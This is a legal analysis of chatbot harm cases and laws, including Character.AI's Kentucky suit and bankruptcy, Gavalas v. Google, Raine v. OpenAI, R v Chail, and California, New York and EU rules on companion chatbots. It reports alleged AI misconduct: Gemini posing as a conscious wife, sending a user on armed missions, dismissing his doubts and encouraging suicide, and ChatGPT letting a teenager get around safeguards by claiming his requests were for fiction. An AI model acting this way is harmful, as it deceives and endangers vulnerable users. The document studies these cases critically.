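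LegalReader's *Kentucky Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI* (2026) reports that Coleman accuses the company of exploiting children's inability to tell real friends from artificial ones. The company's fiction defence is that its characters are entertainment and nobody should take them seriously. Coleman alleges that the description "interactive entertainment" was misleading, because the company used it to present the app to parents as harmless when it knew otherwise. If he can prove that, repeating the description in court would not help the company much.

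In October, Coleman released some passages that the state had blacked out. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) summarises them from a Reuters report. In conversations from 2025, characters allegedly encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. In March 2025, a user emailed the company's help centre to report a character that had mocked a user's mental illness and urged suicide.

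The lawsuit doesn't give the users' ages, although it alleges that some were children. A few lines can't show what came before them, and some may have come from deliberately cruel characters in stories that users had chosen. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 and couldn't, which may mean that newer safeguards work or that a short test missed it.

The email matters most for responsibility because a company that has received a complaint about a particular character, unlike the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons, can't say it had no warning, whatever its disclaimer told the user. A fiction disclaimer also doesn't address abuse by a character. It may correct a false belief about a medical licence, but insults or encouragement to self-harm can harm a user who knows the character is fictional.

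### What bankruptcy does to the claims

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, a few days after those passages became public. The company gave both legal and business reasons for the filing. It cited high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", quoted by Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

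It filed under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. The filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. A family that is suing usually has to file a claim in the bankruptcy and wait for a share of whatever money is left after the costs of the case and higher-priority debts are paid. The pause normally covers only the bankrupt company, so families can generally continue suing other defendants, such as Google or the founders.

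State enforcement is an exception. A government protecting public health or consumers can usually continue its case and obtain an order telling the company to stop. It can also ask a court to decide how much the company owes, but it has to collect that money through the bankruptcy like other creditors. Bankruptcy therefore shouldn't by itself stop Pennsylvania from seeking its injunction or Kentucky from pursuing its suit, but it makes Kentucky much less certain to collect any money it wins.

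The sale of the company may also leave people whom a character injured before the sale unable to sue the business that runs it afterward. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. The buyer would get the app without the seller's debts, and people with claims would have to seek payment from the sale money instead. These terms help creditors, though, because buyers pay more.

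The company announced the winning bids on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered over $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models, and plans to keep the service running. Disney offered $20 million, mainly for a licence to use some of the company's intellectual property. Together the bids roughly match the debt of more than $50 million that the company had reported, but bankruptcy costs are paid first, and nobody yet knows what the disputed claims are worth. A judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

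Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general said in a court notice that any buyer should remove characters that claim to be doctors, therapists or lawyers, and stop misleading users about whether characters are human. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states had been negotiating with the company over such problems but had not reached an agreement. The states also pointed out that the company's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s was voluntary, so a new owner could reverse it.

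Much of the later dispute was about users' private conversations. In November, 42 attorneys general objected that the sale would hand over chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including conversations with "therapist" and "physician" characters, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). Many of the illnesses and suicidal thoughts that people described to these fictional therapists were presumably real. The records also include risk scores for users the company had flagged. If those scores reflect what users typed, the company's systems did not treat every conversation as a game.

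The court appointed an ombudsman to examine the sale's effect on privacy (Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The company now says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This may not protect children who gave a false age, and the states had already warned that the company had probably recorded many minors as adults.

A buyer that does not take on the old company's debts still has to obey the law. General Motors was sold in a similar way in 2009, and Texas later sued the new GM over a data-collection programme, relying partly on the old GM's conduct. In *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2025), the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York granted the new company's request to enforce the terms of the 2009 sale against the state. The new GM had objected to answering for the old company's conduct, which is different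 from claiming a right to break the law after the sale. If Emilie is still offering assessments under a false licence in January, Pennsylvania could sue the new owner for that, but it may have to start the case again.

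## When the parties disagree about whether it was role-play: Gavalas v. Google and Raine v. OpenAI

Character.AI could at least point to a notice in the chat. General assistants such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT have no such notice, because most people use them for emails, homework and travel plans. Users can still drift into role-play with them, and nothing on the screen marks where the story starts or stops. If a user dies, the company may say the conversation was role-play, while the family says the user never knew that.

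### Jonathan Gavalas and "Xia"

Jonathan Gavalas, 36, helped run his father's debt-relief business in Florida. He died by suicide on 2 October 2025, about two months after he started using Gemini. His father, Joel, sued Google in federal court in California on 4 March 2026. No court has tested Joel's allegations, but a Wall Street Journal reporter read transcripts of the conversations for an article that To Vima republished.

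At first Gavalas used Gemini for shopping, writing and travel planning, according to Fortune (2026). He also talked to it about his separation from his wife. In mid-August he asked whether Google's $250-a-month plan would give him "true AI companionship", and Gemini allegedly encouraged him to upgrade (Gizmodo's *Google’s Chatbot Told Man to Give It an Android Body*). He also began using Gemini Live, a voice version that responds to the emotion in a user's voice. When he first heard it, he called it creepy and "way too real".

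His family says Gemini then began to talk as though it were affecting real events, for example by deflecting asteroids from Earth. It called him its husband and king, and he came to believe that it was his conscious wife, Xia.

In September, Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that it needed a robot body and sent him on missions to get one. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) describes his first trip to a storage area near Miami's airport, on 29 September. Gemini had allegedly told him to leave no witnesses. Gavalas took knives and planned to stop a truck carrying a humanoid robot, but no truck came. Two days later, Gemini sent him back for a medical mannequin and gave him a door code. When the code didn't work, Gemini said someone had compromised the mission.

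According to the lawsuit, Gemini then presented death as the way to join it. Gavalas repeatedly said he was afraid and worried about his family, and Gemini allegedly encouraged him anyway.

### Where Google's role-play explanation comes from

Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. The statement adds that AI models are not perfect but doesn't mention role-play.

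That explanation comes from an unnamed spokesperson, whom Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* paraphrases as describing the conversations as a lengthy fantasy role-play. The Guardian probably printed the remark first, since parts of the article match extracts from its 4 March report published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The paraphrase leaves it unclear whether Google meant that Gavalas knew he was in a fantasy or only that Gemini's replies belonged to one. The first claim would be much harder to prove because it concerns his state of mind.

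The transcripts give the explanation some support. Gemini told Gavalas several times that it was a language model engaged in fictitious role-play, and it sometimes tried to end the conversation, according to To Vima, but the story resumed each time.

In court, Google has reportedly relied on other arguments. In a motion to dismiss filed on 15 May, it argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable target for product liability (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). According to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), Google argued in a later filing that the family could not sue over the words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose model, or over "editorial judgments" about when Gemini should refuse to respond. It also said that the First Amendment protects more than speakers. By early December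 there was no reported ruling.

None of these arguments depends on the conversations being fiction, and Google would gain little from disputing what Gavalas believed while the judge has to take the family's allegations as true. The editorial-judgment argument may also weaken the role-play explanation later. If Google decides when Gemini refuses, it also had a part in deciding that this story could continue, and can't easily attribute the story entirely to the user.

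If the case goes to trial, a jury may have to consider what Gavalas believed and what Google could reasonably have assumed. Gemini's own beliefs, if it has any, would not help much in answering either question.

### Who started the story

Gavalas's family alleges, in words quoted by Bloomberg Government, that Gemini took on a persona he "had never requested or initiated". If that is right, Google's role-play explanation is harder to defend, because make-believe usually begins with someone proposing it, and people can't knowingly join a game that nobody has told them about.

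Reports differ on how the persona began. According to AI Law Wiki's summary of the complaint, Gemini started calling itself Xia, but in the Journal's account Gavalas chose the name. Even if he did, choosing a name isn't the same as asking for a persona that claims to be conscious. *‘My Love, My King’* (Stephen N R, 2026) summarises a Journal analysis of more than 4,700 messages and describes a story that both Gemini and Gavalas contributed to. Gemini cast Gavalas as a spy helping it navigate the human world, and he repeatedly steered it back to the story when it broke character.

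The full logs should settle most of this, because they would show when the asteroids, the marriage and the spying first appeared and what Gavalas had typed or said just before. The lawyers would also need any saved instructions or memories that carried the persona between conversations, since these may not appear in the chats.

Even a clear answer would decide only part of the dispute, because someone can propose a game and later forget that it is one, or join a game halfway through and fully understand it.

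### Whether he could step out of it

Soon after he upgraded, Gavalas asked Gemini whether they were in a role-playing experience so realistic that the player wonders if it is a game. If they were role-playing, the truthful answer was yes. According to Gizmodo's account of the complaint, Gemini instead told him that he was having a "dissociation response" and urged him to overcome the "psychological buffer" that kept him from treating its messages as real.

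If the logs confirm this exchange, it is probably the most damaging to Google's explanation. Gavalas had asked directly whether the story was fiction, and the chatbot treated his doubt as a symptom. A player who wants to stop needs a way to speak outside the game, but the chatbot seems to have treated his attempt to do so as part of it.

Google can point to the other occasions in the transcripts, when Gemini did say that it was role-playing. The family's complaint, as quoted in 9to5Google's *Google responds to wrongful death lawsuit in Gemini-related suicide*, says that Google designed Gemini to "never break character", which looks exaggerated given those occasions. It would fit the evidence better to claim that Gemini left the role and then took it up again with a man who had shown signs of believing in it.

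Google could reply that Gavalas was an adult and went back to the story himself. Many users would be annoyed if a single reminder ended their story for good. But going back doesn't show whether he understood it was fiction, because he could have done so either way.

How he returned to the story after a reminder would be more revealing. To take two invented examples, "Let's carry on with the story" would suggest that he understood the reminder. "Are they forcing you to say that?" would suggest that he had made it part of the plot, which is quite possible in a story about federal agents watching him. The logs should contain his actual replies, and they would also show whether Gemini or Gavalas wrote the first line of the story after each reminder.

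### What he did about it

Gavalas acted on the missions in the real world. He quit his job without warning in late September, and he allegedly drove 90 minutes to the storage facility with knives to stop a truck. This is strong evidence that he believed at least part of the story, because people who travel to real places for treasure hunts and live-action games don't usually take knives.

It is weaker evidence of what Google should have realised. Gavalas told Gemini that he had gone to the facility armed, but someone who was only playing might have typed the same thing, as with Dr. Vance's patient. The logs would prove only that he reported the trips, so the lawyers would need phone records or witnesses to confirm that he made them.

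Gemini gave Gavalas real addresses. Sending someone to a real place with instructions to attack a truck is dangerous whether or not he thinks it is a game, so Google didn't need to guess what he believed. The radio station in *Weirum* was liable for a contest that everyone knew was a contest. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told the Journal that if there had been no building at the address he was sent to, Gavalas might have realised that it was a fantasy. A spy story works well with an invented warehouse, so avoiding real targets would have taken very little away from players.

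### What Google's systems had registered

According to AI Law Wiki, the family alleges that Gavalas's account triggered 38 "sensitive query" flags related to self-harm and violence, and that nobody intervened. That number is hard to interpret because software that looks for certain words might also flag a thriller writer's account 38 times. The flags would matter much more if they became more frequent or more serious in his last week, or if they came from messages about his own death rather than about the missions.

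O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, reports that Edelson did not know whether the most alarming conversations had reached Google's human reviewers. Joel Gavalas can't find out from the chats on his son's computer, about 2,000 printed pages' worth, because they contain only what his son could see. They don't include Google's internal risk scores or a record of who looked at the conversations. He would have to get those from Google during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

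The crisis-line referrals are evidence of care, and Google is entitled to rely on them. But they fit awkwardly with the role-play explanation, because a character in a story doesn't need a crisis line. If Gemini gave the number because something in the conversation suggested real danger, then Google's software had detected that this might not be a game. If it gives the number automatically whenever certain words appear, the referrals are weaker evidence both of what Google knew and of how carefully its system responded. According to To Vima, Gemini made a couple of referrals in the final conversation, but earlier that day it had been urging him on.

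### A court that had the conversations: R v Chail

Experts might still disagree about what a user believed even with complete logs, as they did in an English criminal case involving a Replika companion. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle in a metal mask, carrying a loaded crossbow, and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act 1842.

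Mr Justice Hilliard heard six days of psychiatric evidence and considered Chail's conversations with his Replika companion, Sarai (*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, 2023). Chail had joined Replika on 2 December, about three weeks before the attack. He told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether he was mad, and Sarai said it didn't think so. A few days before the attack, he asked whether he could go after his target sooner than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right.

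The character also discouraged him, though not consistently. It told him his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death.

Sarai had suggested romantic role-play on 9 December. When Chail later asked how much of its love was a lie, it told him that it was "a robot through and through", but the next day it said that their love was real. So Chail, like Gavalas, questioned the story and got a plain answer at least once, but the story then resumed.

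The psychiatrists disagreed about how Chail understood this. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought Chail could still recognise that he was talking to an AI, and found very little sign of psychosis in the chats. But Blackwood also thought the supportive programming might have strengthened Chail's intentions. Dr Hafferty, who had treated Chail in hospital, thought he had lost contact with reality.

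Hilliard accepted that Chail was psychotic by the day of the attack. Chail had sometimes tested whether Sarai was real, but Hilliard saw merit in Hafferty's view that Chail did not accept the results. Chail held what Hilliard called a delusional belief that the chatbot let him communicate with an angel he would join after death. A character's truthful statements evidently do not always change what a user believes, so Google will need to show more than that Gemini made them.

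Hilliard nevertheless found Chail's responsibility "still significant", mainly because of the order of events. Chail had thought of killing the Queen early in 2021, when he was not psychotic, and had applied for police and military jobs partly to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow in November, before Sarai existed, so Sarai may have encouraged the plan but could not have given him the idea.

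The judge reduced each of the three sentences by about a sixth for mental disorder. He made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement, which he considered only as part of the evidence about Chail's state of mind. After he made further reductions for the guilty pleas and the overall length, the total was nine years' custody with five more years on licence. Chail was to stay in Broadmoor, a secure hospital, until he was well enough for prison.

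Chail also told the police that he gave up the attack because he remembered being told that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this. Sarai seems to have both encouraged the planned killing and helped to prevent it. It would be odd to credit Sarai with helping to prevent a killing but argue that nothing a fictional companion says can contribute to one.

Companies may cite the case to show that a court held the user responsible, but Hilliard was only sentencing Chail, and Replika's maker was not on trial. The facts of *Gavalas* also differ on the point that mattered most to Hilliard. If Gemini invented the missions, as Joel Gavalas alleges, his son had no earlier plan for it to encourage. The family also says that he had no known history of mental illness, although that would not rule out a first episode.

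### Raine v. OpenAI: fiction as a stated purpose

In *Raine*, fiction was a reason given for making requests to ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive. According to O'Brien's summary, they alleged that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his death. Edelson also represents the Raines.

The parents say that ChatGPT often told their son to seek help, but that he could also get dangerous information by claiming that requests about himself were for fiction. They allege that ChatGPT was the first to mention such a purpose. They also say that he talked openly about his own suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content.

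In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI blamed misuse. Its terms required anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbade using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Edelson replied that OpenAI was accusing a boy of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work.

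OpenAI's argument has some merit. A pharmacist who believes a convincing false story is less to blame than one who asks nothing, and real novelists do ask about terrible things. If an adult who had shown no sign of distress said she was writing a crime novel, then used the answer to hurt herself, the company could fairly say that it had no reason to doubt her.

On the parents' account, however, OpenAI had many reasons to doubt their son. Under California's product liability law, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and OpenAI's rule against getting around safeguards is some evidence that the company expected people to try. The age rule has a similar weakness as a defence, since a company that knows teenagers ignore such rules can't assume that all its users are adults.

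A fiction label can therefore help a company defend against one kind of claim and hurt its defense against another. Suppose the woman with the blood pressure tablets had typed, "Pretend to be my heart specialist." If she later claimed that Dr. Vance had deceived her about being a doctor, that message would be good evidence that she knew he wasn't one.

The Raines allege that the safeguards failed, a claim that doesn't depend on their son having believed a story. The fiction label is part of the alleged design defect because anyone can type it, including the people the safeguards are supposed to protect. Similarly, a cigarette machine that asks customers whether they are adults and accepts any answer is badly designed, even though a customer who lies has also done something wrong.

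A model that took the whole conversation into account would sometimes refuse to help a real writer. If a novelist had mentioned her own depression, ChatGPT might be unhelpful with a chapter about suicide, and she might reasonably resent it. The company could reduce this problem by having the model help with the characters, the grief and the plot while withholding practical details that would work outside the book. Readers rarely need those details, and the *Hit Man* case suggests that judges can tell a depiction from a set of instructions.

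### The user's share

Civil courts can divide blame between the user and the company. In California, the user's percentage of fault reduces the damages but doesn't eliminate them. Since 2023, Florida, where Gavalas lived, has barred most negligence claims by anyone who is more than half to blame. Which state's law applies could matter as much as anything in the logs. If a jury put 60% of the fault on Gavalas, his father could still recover 40% of the damages for negligence under California's rule, but might get nothing under Florida's.

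It isn't obvious what should count towards the user's share of the blame. Breaking the terms of service is weak evidence of fault by itself, particularly when the user is 16. Knowingly giving a false reason for a request is more relevant, but less so if the chatbot suggested that reason. Returning to a story after a clear reminder counts against a healthy adult more than against someone who can no longer understand the reminder. Some courts refuse to count a patient's suicide as the patient's fault when a hospital had a duty to prevent it. A chatbot company will say it is not a hospital and never took custody of anyone, and a family will answer that the company's software repeatedly gave the user a crisis line number.

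## Statutes that exempt games and art, and statutes that do not

Legislators can set duties before anyone is hurt, while courts divide blame afterward. Since 2025, several legislatures have had to decide whether a character in a game or story needs the same rules as one in a companion app. California exempts some game characters and New York exempts none. The European Union has a lighter rule for fiction, but it hardly affects characters that only write text.

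### California's companion chatbot law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's first companion chatbot law in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user’s social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to also cover some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a system can do rather than how a company advertises it.

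The duties fall on the "operator", meaning whoever makes the platform available to users in California. On a service like Character.AI, the operator is the company, not the user who wrote a character's tagline.

If a reasonable person "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human", the operator must give a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial. A fiction disclaimer may not be enough, because humans also write fiction. The operator could reply that no reasonable person would be misled, in which case it would not have to give adults the notice.

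The operator also can't let a chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must include a referral to a crisis service. The law makes no exception for role-play, and it leaves unclear whether a user who types "my knight wants to die" has expressed such thoughts. Showing the referral anyway would be a small burden for the operator.

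Anyone injured because of a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A family using this law wouldn't have to prove, as Garcia tried to, that the app is a product. They would still have to connect the violation to the injury, which would be difficult if the operator's only failure was a missing notice and the user already knew the character was software.

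### The same smuggler in an app and in a game

The law excludes a bot that is "a feature of a video game" only if its replies are limited to the game and it "cannot discuss topics related to mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct" or keep up a conversation on other subjects unrelated to the game. An analysis on Mondaq describes the exclusion the same way.

Suppose a studio invents a smuggler named Ysolde and first releases her in a stand-alone app, where she remembers users, asks about their day and flirts with them. She is clearly a companion chatbot under the law, even though she is fictional.

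The studio then puts her in a pirate game. One evening a player tells her that he has lost his job and has nobody else to talk to. If Ysolde can only reply that the harbour guards are coming, the exemption covers her. If she can ask what happened at work and go on talking about it, it doesn't, even if most players only ever buy maps. A studio that connects its characters to a general language model will probably have to restrict them quite heavily to qualify, because such a model can talk about almost anything. (An in-game character that fails the test still has to meet the basic definition before the law applies to it.)

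Oddly, a thoughtful game about a soldier's depression can't use the exemption if its characters discuss his illness, while a shooting game that never mentions mental health can. This is tolerable because the duties are fairly light. A more serious problem is that the law doesn't require an exempt character to point anyone to help, and a studio might worry that adding a crisis referral would make the character able to "discuss" self-harm and so lose the exemption. The studio could avoid this by having the game display the crisis line's number without Ysolde mentioning it.

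Interactive novels, theatre and art have no similar exemption. A company could call its whole app a game, but the exemption still would not cover characters that chat about users' jobs and marriages.

### "The AI did it on its own"

Another California law, Assembly Bill 316, also took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell cites cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

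This rules out the version of the fiction defence in which the company says the character came up with the line alone. It doesn't stop the company from arguing that the user knew the story was invented. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right, because defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. A company that can't blame the character may therefore argue that it couldn't have foreseen what the character would do, and a jury might find the two arguments hard to tell apart.

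### Pretending to love a child

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law even though Raine's parents are suing the company. The law keeps California's definition of a companion chatbot, and therefore the exemption for games.

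From July 2027, operators that allow children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing certain things. The list in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) includes "Expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child" and claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human". Because the first item covers "simulating", if a character like Daenerys told a 14-year-old that she loved him, the company couldn't answer that she was only pretending. The list also includes attempting to diagnose or treat a child, with an exception for regulated medical devices, so Dr. Vance would have to stop treating children.

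Operators must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, a child gets no more than an hour in one session and two hours a day, and the chatbot doesn't carry memories between conversations. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. The final text lets the operator choose between the two, though Lecher describes alerting parents as compulsory.

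A child who suffers actual harm can sue, but emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation.

The law has two gaps. First, it deletes the 2025 rules for users known to be minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. Nothing in the text delays that deletion beyond the law's start on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement rules begin six months later. Second, the game exemption mentions sexually explicit conduct but not romance, so Ysolde could declare her love to a 12-year-old player as part of the pirate plot and remain exempt, as long as she can't talk about anything outside the game.

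### New York's two laws

New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025. According to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), it covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past interactions to personalise later ones, asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and sustaining a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

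The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's definition as slightly broader than New York's because California's doesn't mention memory or unprompted questions. Industry seems to agree. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a cable and broadband association that opposed a different California chatbot bill asked legislators to use New York's definition.

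But New York's law has no exemption for games. If Ysolde remembers that the player lost his job, asks whether he still feels low and talks it over with him, she counts as an AI companion in either setting. The law's application is less clear if she asks the player's pirate captain whether he misses his drowned brother. Because the brother is fictional, the question may not concern anything "personal to the user", unless the player's own brother has died.

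Operators must detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. They must also tell every user that they aren't communicating with a human, whether or not anyone would be misled. This notice is required at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours after that. Researchers disagree about whether such reminders help. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but the law doesn't give injured users a right to sue.

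New York's second law goes much further for minors. It covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, even if the character doesn't remember the user or act as a friend. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to minors. The first is output suggesting that the system is a "real or fictional individual or character that is human, alive, or experiences human emotions". Others include flattery, personal opinions and implying an "authority figure role". An operator must establish that a user is an adult before offering these features. The bill also voids contract terms that try to waive liability, so a disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't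 release the operator.

Read literally, this covers a lot of harmless fiction. In a history app that lets pupils question Napoleon, he would count as a real human individual, and Ysolde would count as a fictional one even if she could talk only about maps. The law could be read more narrowly, because a character that everyone recognises as software may not be "suggesting" that the software is human. But that reading makes it hard to explain why the legislature included fictional characters. The attorney general has the power to write regulations under the law and could use it to clarify this.

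| Law | Are game characters exempt? | Main duties | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 | Yes, if they can discuss only the game | Notice if users would be misled; suicide protocol | Injured people |
| California, 2026 | Same exemption | Age checks or child settings for all; no simulated romance with children | Prosecutors and harmed children |
| New York, 2025 | No | Regular notices; suicide protocol | Attorney general |
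| New York, 2026 | No | Age checks; 12 kinds of feature barred for minors | Attorney general |

McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are also trying to shape state rules so that some of their key products are exempt. A game exemption at least applies only if the character avoids the subjects that worry legislators. An exemption for "fiction" with no such condition would cover nearly every character on Character.AI.

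### Notices and manipulation under the EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The requirement does not apply where this is "obvious" to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the context. The rule has no exemption for games or fiction, although players will often find it obvious that a pirate in a game is software. It would be much less obvious with Emilie, who was offering appointments.

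Article 50 has a lighter rule for art, but it concerns deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Someone who publishes a deepfake normally has to disclose that it is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", they still have to disclose this, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A filmmaker might put the disclosure in the opening credits.

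A company can't use this rule for written role-play, because text isn't a deepfake. If Ysolde appeared on video with the face of a living actor, the lighter rule might cover the video, but the provider would still have to make sure users knew they were talking to an AI. Even for art, the EU still requires disclosure and relaxes only how it is made.

The Act's ban on harmful manipulation, in Article 5, has applied since 2 February 2025 and has no exception for fiction. It prohibits systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" under certain conditions. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems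 that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

These conditions are hard to meet. The clinging replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested probably didn't cause enough harm to meet them. Thongbue Wongbandue's case would have come closer had it happened in Europe, because a character lied to him about being real and he set out on a journey he wouldn't otherwise have made. Meta could still deny that it used deceptive techniques purposefully. Denying that it meant to hurt anyone would help it less, because under the Act's preamble the ban doesn't require an intention to cause harm.

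Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of Article 50. For a big company, the limit is whichever amount is higher. Authorities collect the fines, so injured users have to seek compensation elsewhere.

### Software, e-books and the EU's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It expressly counts software, including apps, as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

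The directive doesn't settle whether words can count as a product. According to its preamble, information isn't a product, and the rules shouldn't apply to "the content of digital files, such as media files or e-books". This follows *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021), in which the EU's Court of Justice considered a health column in an Austrian newspaper that recommended leaving grated horseradish on aching skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The American case about the mushroom guide had much the same result.

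A chatbot company will compare its characters' replies to the horseradish column. A claimant will answer that an e-book is a finished text that software only displays, whereas a reply is something the software does, more like a wrong turn from a navigation app. The claimant's argument seems stronger, at least where the complaint is that the system kept a doctor character in role after a user mentioned real symptoms. The comparison with the newspaper is stronger if the complaint is only that one sentence was false. Courts will have to decide, and preambles guide their interpretation but are not binding.

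The directive allows compensation for death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Someone who developed a depressive illness after a companion app exploited her attachment could therefore claim if she proved the defect and the causal link. A user could not claim for heartbreak alone after the app changed her companion's personality.

Disclaimers are of limited use against such a claim. Manufacturers can't exclude their liability by contract, and the preamble states that warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe. A disclaimer could still affect how much safety the public is entitled to expect, because courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product and how people could foreseeably use it.

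The directive also helps claimants without access to the software's inner workings. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Both powers would help Joel Gavalas, who has only his son's side of the records. Lawyers will probably argue about whether an update to a chatbot that was on sale before the deadline changed the model enough to make it a new product.

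### Two bills in Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. As introduced, it would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would largely resolve a question that the settlement in Garcia left open. It would also let injured people sue over defective designs and missing warnings, and stop developers from using contracts to escape liability.

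Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act a month later. Their original text would ban AI companions for minors, require age checks, and make chatbots disclose regularly that they aren't human. It would also bar chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals, which would apply to Emilie. The bill has no general exemption for fiction, but it excludes software that can only respond within a narrow purpose, so a tightly limited Ysolde might be exempt.

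Neither bill appeared to have become law by early December 2026. Congress has spent more time on broader packages. The House approved a set of children's online safety measures on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced four bills on subjects including addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had called the House version "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

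### Could the state laws survive a First Amendment challenge?

New York's 2026 law looks the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court held that California couldn't ban the sale of violent video games to minors, and a restriction on fictional characters who claim to have feelings raises a similar problem. From January, a company may be breaking the law if it lets a New York user it knows is 17 talk to an AI Romeo who says he is in love, even though the same user can read *Romeo and Juliet* or act in it at school.

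The state can reply that it is protecting children from deceptive relationships, that the same play remains available everywhere else, and that *Garcia* left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. This reply is convincing for a chatbot that claims to be a person when a child sincerely asks, but much less so for one playing Romeo. To uphold the law, a court would have to read the words about fictional characters narrowly.

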